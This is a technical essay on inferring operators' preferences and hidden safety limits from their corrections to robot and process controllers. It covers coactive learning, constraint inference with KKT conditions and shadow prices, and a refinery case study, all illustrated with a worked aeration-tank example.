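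The feature-difference update predates its use on pushes to a robot. In *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) studied systems whose users respond to a proposal with a better version, though not necessarily the best one. For example, if a search engine ranks pages A, B, C, D and the user clicks on B and D, the user would probably have preferred B, D, A, C. Their algorithm, the *preference perceptron*, subtracts the features of its own version from those of the user's and adds the difference to its weights. Losey and colleagues point out that their own update for robots has the same form.

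Shivaswamy and Joachims proved that a system can learn from such feedback. They call feedback α-informative if it closes at least a fraction α of the gap in value between the system's proposal and the best possible one. Then the average gap over T rounds is at most a constant divided by α√T. This bound halves with four times as many corrections and doubles if users close half the gap instead of all of it. Users' mistakes add a term that depends on their average size and does not shrink if the mistakes continue.

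The theorem concerns the quality of the proposals, so the proposals can become good even if the weights never match the user's. The step size doesn't affect the perceptron's decisions, because all its weights start at zero and a larger step multiplies every weight by the same factor. But a plant's controller starts from weights an engineer chose, so the step size determines how quickly corrections outweigh them.

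Shivaswamy and Joachims also checked whether users' behaviour points to improvements. They used data from an earlier study in which 16 students each answered ten questions using Google. Some of the students had unknowingly received results in reverse order or with the top two swapped. Shivaswamy and Joachims moved the results each student clicked to the top of the list, then scored the new list using relevance rankings from five assessors. The new list was better than the original for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. For most of the rest, moving the clicked results had not changed the order. A plant could run a similar check by asking experienced operators to judge past corrections without telling them which value came from the controller.

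### Learning one feature at a time

Someone who pushes a robot's arm down may accidentally tilt the cup it is holding. The ordinary update then also changes the weight on tilt, and the person has to undo that change with another push. Losey and colleagues tried to prevent this by assuming that each correction is meant to change only one feature.

Ideally, the robot would work out how its best path changes when each weight changes, then pick the weight whose effect best matches the correction. This takes too long to compute in real time, so they assume that changing a weight mostly affects its own feature. The robot then finds the feature that the correction changed most and updates only that feature's weight. They first normalize the features to have the same sensitivity, since otherwise the choice would depend on the units.

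In a simulation where a noisy person tended to pull the cup towards their own body, the robot needed corrections on an average of 5.24 time steps with the ordinary update and 3.56 with the one-feature rule. When the simulated person made no mistakes, the two rules performed identically.

The rule works badly for the tank. B's change moves s by 0.4 and 1/s by 0.208. If the analyst rescales the features to have equal slopes at 1.2, the changes are 0.4 and 0.3. Energy changes most either way, so the rule lowers B's energy weight and leaves the ammonia weight unchanged. With the rescaled features, it would adjust the energy weight after every setpoint increase and the ammonia weight after every decrease, simply because the curve 1/s flattens as s rises. An operator with only one setpoint cannot change one feature without changing the other. The rule makes more sense where operators can adjust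 several setpoints, such as oxygen and sludge removal, and might disturb one feature while correcting another.

### Two studies with people and a robot arm

Losey and colleagues tested the method with a seven-jointed robot arm that started each task with a wrong objective. The researchers chose the right objective, showed participants the desired path, and asked them to correct the robot.

In the first study, ten people worked with a robot that had to carry a cup without tilting it, keep it close to the table, or avoid passing over a laptop. Each participant did every task twice with a robot that learned from pushes and twice with one that gave way and then returned to its plan. With the learning robot, participants used significantly less force and spent less time pushing, and the robot's path was closer to the desired one (p < 0.0001 for all three). On a seven-point scale, they rated how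 well the robot understood them at 5.10 for the learning robot and 1.70 for the other. They did not find the learning robot more predictable than the other. One participant said that after a hard enough push it sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode".

The second study compared the ordinary update with the one-feature rule in twelve people across two tasks. Only the weight on the cup's height was wrong in the first task, while the weights on both its height and its tilt were wrong in the other.

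| Measure | Height wrong | Height and tilt wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between final and true weights | No significant difference | One-feature rule better (p < 0.0001) |
| Error in height on the final learned path | One-feature rule worse (p < 0.001) | One-feature rule better (p < 0.0001) |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer with the one-feature rule | Fewer with the one-feature rule |

Participants also said they had to undo fewer mistakes with the one-feature rule, although the researchers had told them which rule the robot was using. The rules did not differ significantly in how long or how hard people pushed.

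These studies are small, and nearly all the participants had technical backgrounds. They show that the update can recover an objective that people have just seen demonstrated, when it depends on two or three features already in the robot's model. An operator's objective may include features missing from the controller's model, and corrections that the model cannot explain for this reason need separate treatment.

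### Sequences of corrections

The update treats each correction as independent, which can make the estimate badly wrong when someone needs several corrections to carry out one plan. In the main example from *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021), two robot arms carry a bag of groceries towards a wet part of a table. A person can push only one arm at a time. The first push moves that arm towards a dry spot but squeezes the bag, and the second moves the other arm and restores the bag's shape. A robot that interprets the first push separately from the second learns that squeezing the bag is fine.

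Li and colleagues instead score the whole sequence of corrections. For each candidate set of weights, they add up the value of every intermediate path, counting older ones less, and subtract the total effort. They compare this score with the best the person could have achieved with the same number of corrections. A candidate becomes less likely if a person with those weights would have corrected the robot very differently. Finding the best sequence is slow, so they compute it in advance for each candidate.

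Nine people corrected the real arms, five times each, and the method was used to pick the right weights from three candidates. Scoring the sequence picked the right weights 82% of the time, compared with 53% for comparing only the first and last paths and 31% for treating the corrections as independent, which is no better than guessing. In a browser simulation with 15 people, comparing the first and last paths did about as well as scoring the sequence with one robot, but much worse with two.

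Operators also make corrections in sequence. Suppose B had raised the oxygen setpoint from 1.2 to 2.0, then lowered it to 1.6 an hour later. If each change is an independent improvement, the first gives θ > 24 and the second gives θ < 32, so B's ideal lies between 1.55 and 1.79, a much narrower range than the final value alone provides. But B may have planned from the start to clear the ammonia with an hour of extra air and then settle at 1.6. In that case B never wanted to keep the setpoint at 2.0, and the lower bound of 24 is wrong. To tell whether such a plan makes sense, the analyst would need a model of how ammonia responds over that hour.

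### Work since 2025

Recent research has mostly adopted the weaker reading, that a correction is better than what it replaced. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) applies it to a robot's estimates of how good each action is. If the estimate for the robot's own action is still higher than for the human's at the moment of intervention, the method lowers the estimates for the steps that led there. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) uses corrections only to decide which kinds of adjustment are worth exploring, then chooses the adjustment by measured reward. This handles clumsy corrections well, but it requires a trustworthy reward, and an operator's correction calls the plant's written objective into question. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) considers both readings for text. It analyses ways for a language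 model to learn from users' edits, including treating the edited text as an example to copy or merely as preferable to the original.

The largest test with real corrections is in Wang and Fitzgerald's *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026), which compared several ways of inferring a task's goal from 876 corrections that 120 people had made to a robot arm. One version assumed only that the corrected path was better, point by point, than the one it replaced. Its error was 0.073 when a small neural network scored the paths and 1.574 when a weighted sum of features did. It did about as well on people it had not been trained on. A version that also learned from the robot's behaviour before the person stepped in had the lowest error, but the difference was not significant. The weaker reading can therefore contain enough information to infer a goal, but a weighted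 sum like the tank's J may be too simple to recover it. A neural network needs more corrections than many plants will have, and its score is harder for an engineer to check than a single θ.

More data does not help if the relevant features always change together. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, placed a cup next to a laptop that a robot should avoid. Corrections to the robot's path did not teach any of their models that the laptop was the problem, because moving away from one object also meant moving away from the other. When they kept the path fixed and moved the laptop instead, one of the models learned the right feature. They generated all the corrections themselves and have not yet tested the idea on users. In a plant, an instructor could use a training simulator in the same way, holding the oxygen setpoint at 1.2 and varying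 the incoming ammonia until the operator no longer wanted to change anything.

To learn more from each correction, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, assume that a person who takes over from a simulated car would prefer the same action in the next few predicted states. After 10,000 steps of training with a human supervisor, the car completed 76% of its test drives, compared with 46% for the best rival method. Extending each correction over four predicted steps worked best. With longer extensions, performance eventually fell because the person's first action was no longer what they would have done later. B chose 1.6 in response to an ammonia reading of 4.1 mg/L, and assuming that B still wanted 1.6 once the ammonia had fallen would be similarly risky.

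The work closest to a plant is by Krupa and colleagues, who learn a model predictive controller's objective from choices between two trajectories. The probability of preferring the first is

P = 1/(1 + exp(J₁ − J₂))

where J₁ and J₂ are the two trajectories' costs under the weights being learned. This is the Boltzmann model with only two options. For B's correction it gives a probability of 27% if θ = 14.4, 50% if θ = 19.2 and 79% if θ = 25.6.

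They tested the method on a simulation of three masses connected by springs, with a hidden formula standing in for the human. Controllers with random weights performed 83% worse on average than one with the true weights. Learning from 20 comparisons reduced the gap to 36%, 400 to 4% and 1,000 to 1.3%. More comparisons didn't always help, and 60 gave a better controller than 100. The learned weights did not necessarily resemble the true ones even when the controller performed well, so an engineer should be careful about reading them as a description of what the operator cares about.

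Hundreds of comparisons are a lot to ask of an operator. In *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences*, El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues (2026) reduce the number by choosing pairs whose outcome the current model cannot predict and that differ from each other and from earlier pairs. They compare only trajectories that start from the same state, because a trajectory that starts closer to the target looks better whatever the controller did. A correction meets this condition if the record contains what the controller proposed at that moment. But analysts cannot choose which corrections operators make, and collecting 400 at one a day would take over a year.

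### What carries over to a plant

Estimating a preference is in one respect easier in a plant than with a robot arm. The robot has to infer the path a person wants from a push, whereas B typed the setpoint, 1.6. The controller's proposal is also available, either from storage or by replay.

Corrections require effort in both settings, which is one reason to take them seriously. Pushing an arm twice as far takes more effort, so people may stop before they reach their ideal. In a control room, typing 1.6 is no harder than typing 1.3, and the effort is closer to a fixed amount, spent on noticing the problem, deciding what to do and perhaps explaining it to the next shift. If B considers this effort equivalent to 0.5 units of J, the change to 1.6 must improve J by at least 0.5, and the lower bound on θ rises from 19.2 to 21.6.

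The tank's slow response is a more serious difference. In the first robot study, each movement lasted 15 seconds and people could see immediately whether a push had worked. The tank's ammonia alarm cleared 47 minutes after B's first change. B had to choose a setpoint by predicting how the tank would respond, so a high setpoint may reflect a pessimistic prediction rather than a high θ. Operators may also move in small steps while they wait to see the effect, and an early entry would then understate the change they want. Losey and colleagues acknowledge that preferences about timing would require a different way of inferring what the person intended.

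Operators also round their entries. If B was thinking in steps of 0.1, an entry of 1.6 could mean an optimum anywhere from 1.55 to 1.65, which gives a θ between 24.0 and 27.2. With steps of 0.2, the range is 22.5 to 28.9. The weaker reading, that B preferred 1.6 to 1.2, avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how B arrived at 1.6. Some methods use only the direction of a correction, not its size, but they are more useful for estimating limits.

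Finally, a robot in these studies learned from one person at a time, while a plant has several shifts. Suppose the controller uses a step of 5 and proposes 1.39 after B's correction. Operator C, who was happy with 1.2, changes it back, and the next update lowers the proposal to 1.29. The proposal is now between the values the two operators want, and both will probably keep correcting it. With p fixed at 10, the inequalities require θ to be above 19.2 for B's change and below 16.7 for C's, so no single weight can explain both. A better approach is to estimate θ separately for each operator and combine the estimates only if they agree.

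## Estimating a hidden limit from a tightened limit or a clamped output

Operator B could also have got more oxygen into the aeration tank by raising the lower limit from 0.5 to 1.5 mg/L. A limit gives a different kind of evidence from a setpoint, because it only rules out part of the range.

If B enters a setpoint of 1.5, and 1.5 is B's ideal, then θ is 22.5 and the analyst can work out what B would choose at any energy price. If B raises the lower limit to 1.5, the analyst learns only that B objects to something below 1.5. B may not care whether the controller picks 1.7 or 2.5, so the limit doesn't show that 1.5 is B's ideal. Operators sometimes relax limits too, and an operator who lowers the limit to 0.4 presumably considers 0.4 acceptable.

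The log records the operator's limit but not the hidden constraint behind it. Perhaps B thinks the bacteria suffer below 1.3 and added a safety margin of 0.2. In other cases the operator never enters a limit, and the analyst sees only that the operator avoids part of the range. Most constraint-inference methods address this harder case.

### The conditions for an optimum under a limit

Suppose someone minimizes the tank's cost, J(s) = 10s + 14.4/s, but refuses to let the setpoint fall below some value L. We can write the refusal as c(s) ≤ 0, where c(s) = L − s. The best permitted setpoint then satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which introduce one new number, the multiplier λ:

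| Condition in words | In symbols | At the tank |
|---|---|---|
| The choice respects the limit | c(s) ≤ 0 | s is at least L |
| The limit can only push away from the forbidden side | λ ≥ 0 | The limit can only push oxygen up |
| A limit pushes only if it is binding | λ·c(s) = 0 | Either λ = 0 or s = L |
| The push exactly balances the slope of the cost | J′(s) + λ·c′(s) = 0 | λ = 10 − 14.4/s² |

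A controller solves these conditions for s given L, whereas constraint inference uses them to find L from s. If the operator keeps choosing 1.5, the slope of the cost there is 10 − 6.4 = 3.6, so λ is 3.6. Because λ is not zero, the limit must be binding, so L is 1.5. If the operator chooses 1.2, the slope and λ are both zero, and any L up to 1.2 fits equally well. The conditions can therefore locate a limit only when it is binding with a nonzero λ.

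This reasoning assumes that the operator and the controller share the objective J, because a higher weight on ammonia could also explain the operator's choice of 1.5.

### What a limit costs

The multiplier is also the limit's shadow price, which is how much the minimum achievable cost changes per unit change in the limit. At a lower limit of 1.5 mg/L, the shadow price is 3.6, so raising the limit by another 0.01 mg/L would add about 0.036 to the cost.

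The price is accurate only for small moves. Returning the limit all the way to 0.5 would save 0.6, not 3.6, because the controller would stop at 1.2. The price also depends on conditions:

| Energy price p | Setpoint with a lower limit of 1.5 | Shadow price | Total cost of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 2.0 mg/L | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 mg/L | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| 22.5 | 1.5 mg/L | 16.1 | 7.35 |

An operator who deliberately keeps the limit at 1.5 while power is expensive gives up 7.35 for whatever the limit protects. This is much stronger evidence that the operator values that protection than keeping the limit while power is cheap and the limit costs nothing. The inference holds only if the operator knows what the limit costs and remembers that it is there.

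### Two days at a refinery

In their refinery study, Vargan and colleagues calculated shadow prices for limits that real operators had set. The controller runs a distillation column that separates the products of a catalytic cracker at the Slovnaft refinery in Bratislava. It handles 47 variables, of which 23 are controlled, 11 are manipulated and 13 are disturbances. The analysis covered 19 controlled and 10 manipulated variables, each with a high and a low limit, for a total of 58 limits.

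Operators can replace any of these design limits with their own, and with so many variables it is hard to spot by eye which operator limits are costing money.

The paper works through hour 26 of a 48-hour record. Eight limits were binding. The team set one aside because its variable had already gone past its limit, and ranked the other seven by multiplier:

| Limit | Multiplier | Recommendation |
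|---|---|---|
| Manipulated variable 2, high | 24,000,000 | Keep |
| Controlled variable 10, low | 21,000,000 | Keep |
| Manipulated variable 4, low | 810,000 | Keep |
| Controlled variable 20, high | 9,999.0 | Restore the design limit |
| Controlled variable 8, high | 9,999.0 | Restore the design limit |
| Controlled variable 14, low | 1,380.4 | Keep |
| Controlled variable 1, high | 100.0 | Restore the design limit |

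The limits marked "keep" were at their design values, so they are not evidence about the operators, even if their multipliers are large. Operators had changed only the other three, lowering the high limit on controlled variable 20 from 369 to 368, on variable 8 from 326 to 316, and on variable 1 from 195 to 191.5.

To check the multipliers, Vargan and colleagues restored each of the three design limits in turn, solved the problem again, and divided the saving by the distance the limit had moved. At the tank, this calculation would give 0.6 per mg/L instead of 3.6. At the refinery, the two methods agreed for variables 20 and 8 but gave 93.2 and 100 for variable 1. The team concludes that the multipliers are accurate enough for practical use, since operators tighten limits carefully and rarely change the structure of the optimum.

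Ranking limits by multiplier can still mislead, because it ignores how far each limit moved. Variables 20 and 8 have the same multiplier, but the operators moved the limit on variable 8 ten times as far. Restoring that limit would improve the objective by about 100,000 units, compared with 10,000 for variable 20 and 326 for variable 1.

The limit that an operator restored after 12 hours was on variable 20, and the temporary change looks like a response to a passing disturbance. The limits on variables 8 and 1 have no such obvious explanation. *Steady-State Analysis of Industrial MPC Controllers*, a poster by Vargan, Puk and colleagues about the same column, lists when some of the losses occurred. The limit on variable 1 caused losses from one in the morning on the first day until the record ended 47 hours later. A limit on manipulated variable 11 began causing losses around midday on both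 days and kept causing them for at least 11 hours. This pattern could come from a routine or from something in the process that changes every afternoon, but two days are too few to tell.

The refinery now uses the procedure. Its advice to restore a costly operator limit to its design value assumes that the design limit is still right. If an operator lowered the limit on variable 8 because of a damaged tray that the documentation doesn't mention, the multiplier would be the same, and following the advice could do harm. Because the multiplier measures what a limit costs, it is a good way to decide which limits to ask operators about first, but it contains no information about what the limit protects.

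### Do the multipliers of 9,999 measure money?

The multiplier of 9,999 is probably the penalty that engineers chose for exceeding a soft limit, rather than the profit lost per unit. A soft limit is one that the controller may exceed by incurring a penalty.

Suppose the tank's lower limit of 1.5 is soft, with a penalty of 10 for every mg/L below it. Going below 1.5 saves at most 3.6 per mg/L, so the controller stays at 1.5 and the multiplier is 3.6. If the penalty is only 2, the controller breaks the limit and goes down to 1.34, where the slope of J is 2, and the multiplier is 2. If the energy price then rises to 22.5, the setpoint falls to 0.84 but the multiplier is still 2. Once a controller breaks a soft limit, the multiplier equals the penalty weight and no longer depends on the economics of the plant.

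Control theorists use the same relationship to choose penalties. *Receding-horizon Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Hard Input Constraints* (2015) explains that a soft limit behaves like a hard one if its penalty weight exceeds the largest multiplier the problem can produce. The controller then breaks the limit only when it cannot avoid doing so.

Vargan and colleagues use soft limits with penalties of this kind but don't report the weights, so the evidence for the penalty explanation is circumstantial. Controlled variables 20 and 8 have multipliers that are identical to five figures. Engineers often give several limits the same weight, but two different process variables are very unlikely to be worth exactly the same profit per unit. The multiplier of exactly 100.0 for variable 1 also looks like a value someone chose. It fell to 93.2 when the team restored the whole 3.5 units, as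 we would expect if the first part of the move ended the violation and the rest was worth less.

The objective's values also seem too large to be amounts of money. The slides for the paper call the loss a profit loss but give no currency. The poster lists a loss of 90,206.8 on variable 8 as 9.02 × 10⁻⁶ of the total, so the total is about ten billion, which is not a believable profit for one distillation column in any major currency.

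One detail suggests otherwise. The team excluded the eighth limit because its variable had violated its high soft limit, which may mean that the other seven variables had not violated theirs. Their multipliers would then normally be below the penalty weights. But the wording is ambiguous, and I don't think this detail outweighs the identical values.

If 9,999 is a penalty, it doesn't show that the operators valued whatever they were protecting at 9,999 per unit. The analyst can find what the operator limit costs by leaving out the penalties and comparing only the economic part of the objective with and without the limit. For the tank with a penalty of 2, the economic part is 24.15 with the limit and 24 without it, so the limit costs 0.15.

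### Better-looking options left unused

When nobody has entered a limit, the evidence for one is the options the operator passed over. At the tank, the controller's formula gives a setpoint of 1.5 a penalty of 24.6, and it gives every setpoint between 0.96 and 1.5 a lower penalty. If B shares that objective and chose the best permitted setpoint, all of those lower-penalty setpoints must be forbidden.

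This argument does not apply to setpoints below 0.96. They look worse than 1.5, so B had no reason to use them even if they were allowed. We can conclude that they were forbidden only by assuming that the constraint is a simple lower limit. All of these methods depend heavily on assumptions about the shape of the constraint.

People are not perfect optimizers, so Scobee and Sastry made the argument probabilistic in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They combined it with the Boltzmann model. Under a lower limit L, the probability of choosing the setpoint s is

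P(s | L) = exp(−J(s)) / Σ exp(−J(s′))

where the sum covers only permitted setpoints, and any forbidden setpoint has probability zero. Forbidding an attractive option makes the remaining ones more likely. If B chooses from steps of 0.1 between 0.5 and 3.0, the probabilities are:

| Hidden lower limit | Probability that B chooses 1.5 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% |
| 1.2 | 13% |
| 1.4 | 25% |
| 1.5 | 38% |
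| 1.6 | 0% |

B's choice is about four times as likely under a limit of 1.5 as under the controller's own limit of 0.5. A single choice is therefore weak evidence, but five independent choices of 1.5 would favour the higher limit by about 1,500 to 1.

The likelihood is always highest for the tightest limit that permits everything the operator did. If the method could forbid any setpoint, it would forbid everything except 1.5. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) notes that different sets of constraints can explain the same behaviour, which is why researchers look for a minimal set. Checking every combination of constraints is intractable, so greedy methods add them one at a time, starting with the one that explains the most. The grid example in the survey by Liu and colleagues works in much the same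 way.

### From grids to continuous processes

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) explains that the original method worked only in discrete settings, such as the squares of a grid, and that Malik and colleagues extended it to continuous ones in 2021. They replaced the list of candidate constraints with a learned function that scores how safe each action is in each state, so the method can be applied to quantities like oxygen and temperature.

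Papadopoulos and Vouros point out that a trajectory's score is the product of its steps' scores, so one unfamiliar step can give the whole trajectory a low score. Even without such a step, a trajectory of 50 steps that each score 0.98 would score only 0.36.

A later version by Kim and colleagues learns from several tasks that share the same constraint, and Yang and Sibai report that it can recover tighter constraints. A plant's changing prices and loads are similar to these different tasks. The tank's controller approaches the lower limit only when power is fairly expensive, so data from a month of cheap power would contain no evidence of where that limit is.

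Yang and Sibai also explain that when an expert departs from the expected behaviour for reasons unrelated to safety, the method adds the states the expert avoided to the forbidden set, making the learned constraint too strict. For example, if operators avoid an oxygen setpoint of 1.0 because a previous supervisor disliked it, the method will classify 1.0 as unsafe.

### The counterfactual KKT method

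These methods are difficult to use in a plant because many of them learn by trial and error and may break the constraint in the process. The main existing offline method avoids this but needs extra records of behaviour that may have broken the constraint. Methods based on the KKT conditions need only good demonstrations, but they usually require an exact model of the process. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) aims to avoid all three problems.

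Counterfactual KKT first learns a model of the process from the expert's records. It then makes small random changes to the expert's actions and uses the model to predict the results. If a changed version would have earned more than the expert did, the method treats that as evidence of a forbidden region. A neural network learns to mark these regions while keeping the expert's own behaviour close to satisfying the KKT conditions. The changed actions are tested only in the model, so nobody has to carry out a dangerous one.

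Zhang and colleagues prove that this method works in the ideal case, where the expert found the best permitted course of action. Any alternative that scores higher must then break a constraint, because otherwise it would be a permitted course of action better than the best one. The proof requires the score to include what happens after the comparison ends. Running the tank at 0.8 for an hour saves electricity but leaves ammonia to deal with later, so comparing only that hour would wrongly suggest that 0.8 was forbidden. The method therefore adds an estimate of the value of the final state.

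When the researchers told the method what form the constraint took, it had to find only one number, from one demonstration in each of four simulated systems:

| Simulated system | True limit | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 64 | 64 |
| HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner | −3.0 | −2.98 |
| Swimmer | 0.04 | 0.048 |
| BlockedAnt, a four-legged walker | −3.0 | −2.05 |

The error was large for BlockedAnt, whose demonstration satisfied the KKT conditions less well than the others, meaning that the demonstrator was further from optimal. An analyst can calculate how badly the conditions fail before trusting an inferred limit, and should expect operators to satisfy them less well than a simulated expert does.

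The next test of the neural network used four mazes with hidden obstacles. The overlap between the learned and true forbidden regions, measured as the area they shared divided by the area covered by either, averaged 0.707, compared with 0.425 for ICSDICE, the main offline method. In five harder robot tasks, policies trained with the learned constraint violated the true constraint 35% to 97% less often than ICSDICE's policies did. They earned more reward in two of the tasks, but in the other three they gained some of the extra safety by giving up performance.

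These tests all used simulated experts with a known objective, so they don't show how well the method would work with a control-room operator. The learned model also becomes less reliable further from the demonstrations. If it wrongly predicts that the tank can run on less air, the method will calculate a saving that doesn't exist and infer a limit to explain why the operator didn't make it.

### Learning a limit from the direction of each correction

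In *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use human corrections to a predictive controller to estimate a safety constraint. Engineers have already written the controller's objective, so only the constraint is unknown. The method uses only the direction of each correction, so pressing "raise" five times has the same effect as pressing it once, and there is no step size to get wrong.

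The method makes two main assumptions about people. Their corrections, on average, make the plan better by their own standards, which combine the task with safety. They also correct the controller before it breaks the constraint, since there is no point in steering a car after it has crashed. The controller, for its part, keeps a small distance from the limit by adding a penalty that grows as it gets closer. For the tank, it would minimize

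J(s) − γ·ln(s − L)

where γ determines how much distance it keeps.

Suppose the hidden lower limit L is between 0.5 and 1.5, and γ is 1.8. The controller starts at the midpoint, L = 1.0, for which the best setpoint is 1.5. If B presses "raise", the limit must be above 1.0, because someone with a lower limit would have wanted less oxygen at that point. The controller then moves to the next midpoint, L = 1.25, and changes the setpoint to 1.64. If B now presses "lower", the limit must be below 1.25. The two key presses have reduced the width of the range from 1.0 to 0.25.

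A constraint with several unknown weights can be estimated in the same way, except that the possible weights fill a many-sided shape instead of an interval. Each correction cuts the shape through the current guess and rules out everything on one side of the cut. The method uses the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the shape as its guess, so that each cut removes a large part of the shape.

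Xie and colleagues prove that each correction then removes at least 1/r of the remaining volume, where r is the number of unknown weights. If V₀ is the initial volume and V is the volume of constraints the person would accept, the controller must find an acceptable one within about

ln(V/V₀) / ln(1 − 1/r)

corrections. The number rises quickly with r. If the acceptable values cover a tenth of the initial range for each weight, two weights need at most 7 corrections and ten weights need up to 219. A plant should therefore use this method for one or two suspected limits at a time.

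The guarantee holds only if the initial set contains an acceptable constraint. If it doesn't, the guesses move towards the edge of the set. If B's hidden limit had been 1.8, B would have kept pressing "raise", and the guesses would have gone from 1.0 to 1.25 to 1.375, approaching 1.5. When the last guess is very close to the edge, the method reports that the initial set was probably wrong. In a simulation with a deliberately wrong set, it stopped after seven corrections. This warning is useful, but a true hidden limit of 1.49 would also trigger it.

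### How well it worked with people

Fifteen students tested the method on three tasks. They used a keyboard to steer a simulated drone through a gate and a simulated robot arm through a slot, ten times each. They also pushed a real arm to teach it to pour water into a sink as it moved past, five times each. A simulated trial failed if the student gave up or needed more than 25 corrections. The limit for the real arm was 15 corrections.

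| Task | Success rate | Average corrections in successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated drone | 89.3% | 15.7 |
| Simulated arm | 89.3% | 16.5 |
| Real arm pouring water | 84.0% | 6.9 |

These results are good given that the participants were new to the tasks and made ordinary mistakes in their corrections. In a separate pendulum simulation, the method needed an average of 11.8 corrections, compared with 240 for a method that also used the size of each correction. The second method did worse because it treated those sizes as exact measurements.

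Mistaken corrections caused most of the failures. Once a wrong correction cuts away the true constraint, later corrections cannot bring it back. In one failed trial, a student pressed "up" by mistake at the start and never recovered. Xie and colleagues suggest making each cut a little less strict or filtering out suspicious corrections, but have tested neither. Some corrections in a plant respond to a faulty sensor or a misread display, so I would want one of these safeguards before using the method there.

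The drone experiment also shows that corrections can miss limits the system doesn't approach. All the targets were higher than the gate, so the drone kept approaching the gate's top edge, and the students corrected it there. The learned constraint matched the top edge well but did not include the bottom one. A drone with a target below the gate would probably have crashed. Similarly, corrections from a wet winter may reveal a blower's maximum output limit but not its minimum.

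### How far a clamp is from the hidden limit

People who correct a controller before it reaches a limit leave a safety margin, and the analyst has to allow for it. Xie and colleagues compared their method with one that assumes people intervene close to the limit. When the simulated person intervened early, the other method inferred the wrong constraint. Their method still found the right one, because it assumes only that the controller has not yet reached the limit.

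Part of a margin may be physically necessary. Yang and Sibai cite a proof by Qadri and colleagues that an ideal constraint-inference method, learning from an expert who performs several tasks, would recover the set of states from which failure is unavoidable, not just the failures themselves. A blower running at 75% may be safe at that moment, but if it cannot slow down before its motor overheats, a competent operator will treat 75% as forbidden. The inferred limit would be correct for that blower but too strict for one that slows down faster.

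Operators may also add a margin to one that engineers have already included. Vargan and colleagues describe soft limits at the refinery that are set inside the hard limits to create a buffer. An operator who doesn't know about the buffer and tightens a limit there adds a second margin to protect the same equipment.

Suppose that an operator at the aeration plant clamps a blower at 70% of its maximum output, because the motor overheats somewhere above that. The log contains the clamp but not the margin. If operators at this plant usually leave 0, 5 or 10 percentage points, there are three possibilities:

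| Safety margin | Hidden limit | Would 78% have been acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 70% | No |
| 5 points | 75% | No |
| 10 points | 80% | Yes |

The operator would enter a clamp of 70% whether the hidden limit was 70%, 75% or 80%, so we can't identify the limit from the clamp alone. But suppose the historian shows that the blower ran at 78% for an afternoon last month while the same operator watched and did nothing. That would have been unacceptable with a limit of 70% or 75%, so only 80% remains possible, and the operator must have left a margin of 10 points.

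This conclusion depends on the motor being in the same condition on both days. If a bearing has worn since last month, or the air is much warmer now, the limit may have fallen from 80% to 70%, which would make the earlier run irrelevant. The earlier run must also have lasted long enough for the motor to heat up.

The operator may also not have been paying attention during the earlier run. If the three limits were equally likely to begin with, and an operator would notice and stop an unacceptable run 80% of the time, the earlier run raises the probability that the limit is 80% from one third to 71%. The other two limits keep about 14% each. That justifies asking the operator about the margin, but I would not raise the clamp to 80% on that evidence alone.

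## Deciding between a hidden limit, a different weighting and a wrong process model

Suppose the controller proposes an oxygen setpoint of 1.2 mg/L and operator B insists on at least 1.5. B may be protecting a limit of 1.5 that the controller lacks. B may give ammonia more weight than the controller does, with a θ of 22.5 instead of 14.4. Or B may use the same weighting but know that the controller underestimates the ammonia in the outflow. While conditions stay the same, all three explanations predict a setpoint of 1.5, so seeing the same correction repeatedly doesn't help tell them apart.

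### Why a limit can look like a penalty

At an energy price of 10, a lower limit of 1.5 has a shadow price of 3.6 per mg/L. Now remove the limit and charge the controller 3.6 for every mg/L below 1.5, with an equal credit for every mg/L above it. The cost becomes

10s + 14.4/s + 3.6(1.5 − s) = 6.4s + 14.4/s + 5.4

which is lowest at √(14.4/6.4) = 1.5. The controller chooses the same setpoint as it would under the limit, and even the total cost, 24.6, is the same. The new formula also describes someone with no limit at all who thinks energy costs 6.4 instead of 10.

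Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this equivalence. A decision problem with limits has the same solution as one that replaces each limit with a penalty at its shadow price. The proof requires that some course of action satisfy every limit with room to spare, and that the objective have a single best solution. The tank meets both conditions.

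A given penalty imitates a limit under only one set of conditions. If the energy price doubles to 20, the penalty must rise from 3.6 to 13.6 to keep the setpoint at 1.5. With the old penalty, the setpoint falls to 0.94. Telling the limit and the penalty apart requires a change that affects how much the limit costs but not the limit itself, such as a change in the electricity price.

### The price test

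The table compares the setpoints that different people would want as the price changes. The last column is for someone with a soft limit who accepts a fixed penalty of 3.6 for each mg/L below 1.5.

| Energy price p | Controller alone | θ = 22.5 | Hard limit of 1.5 | Soft limit of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.70 mg/L | 2.12 mg/L | 1.70 mg/L | 1.70 mg/L |
| 10 | 1.20 mg/L | 1.50 mg/L | 1.50 mg/L | 1.50 mg/L |
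| 20 | 0.85 mg/L | 1.06 mg/L | 1.50 mg/L | 0.94 mg/L |

When power is cheap, an operator who gives ammonia more weight wants a setpoint well above the controller's proposal, while one protecting a hard limit has no reason to change the proposal. When power is expensive, the first operator accepts a setpoint of 1.06, but the second stays at 1.5.

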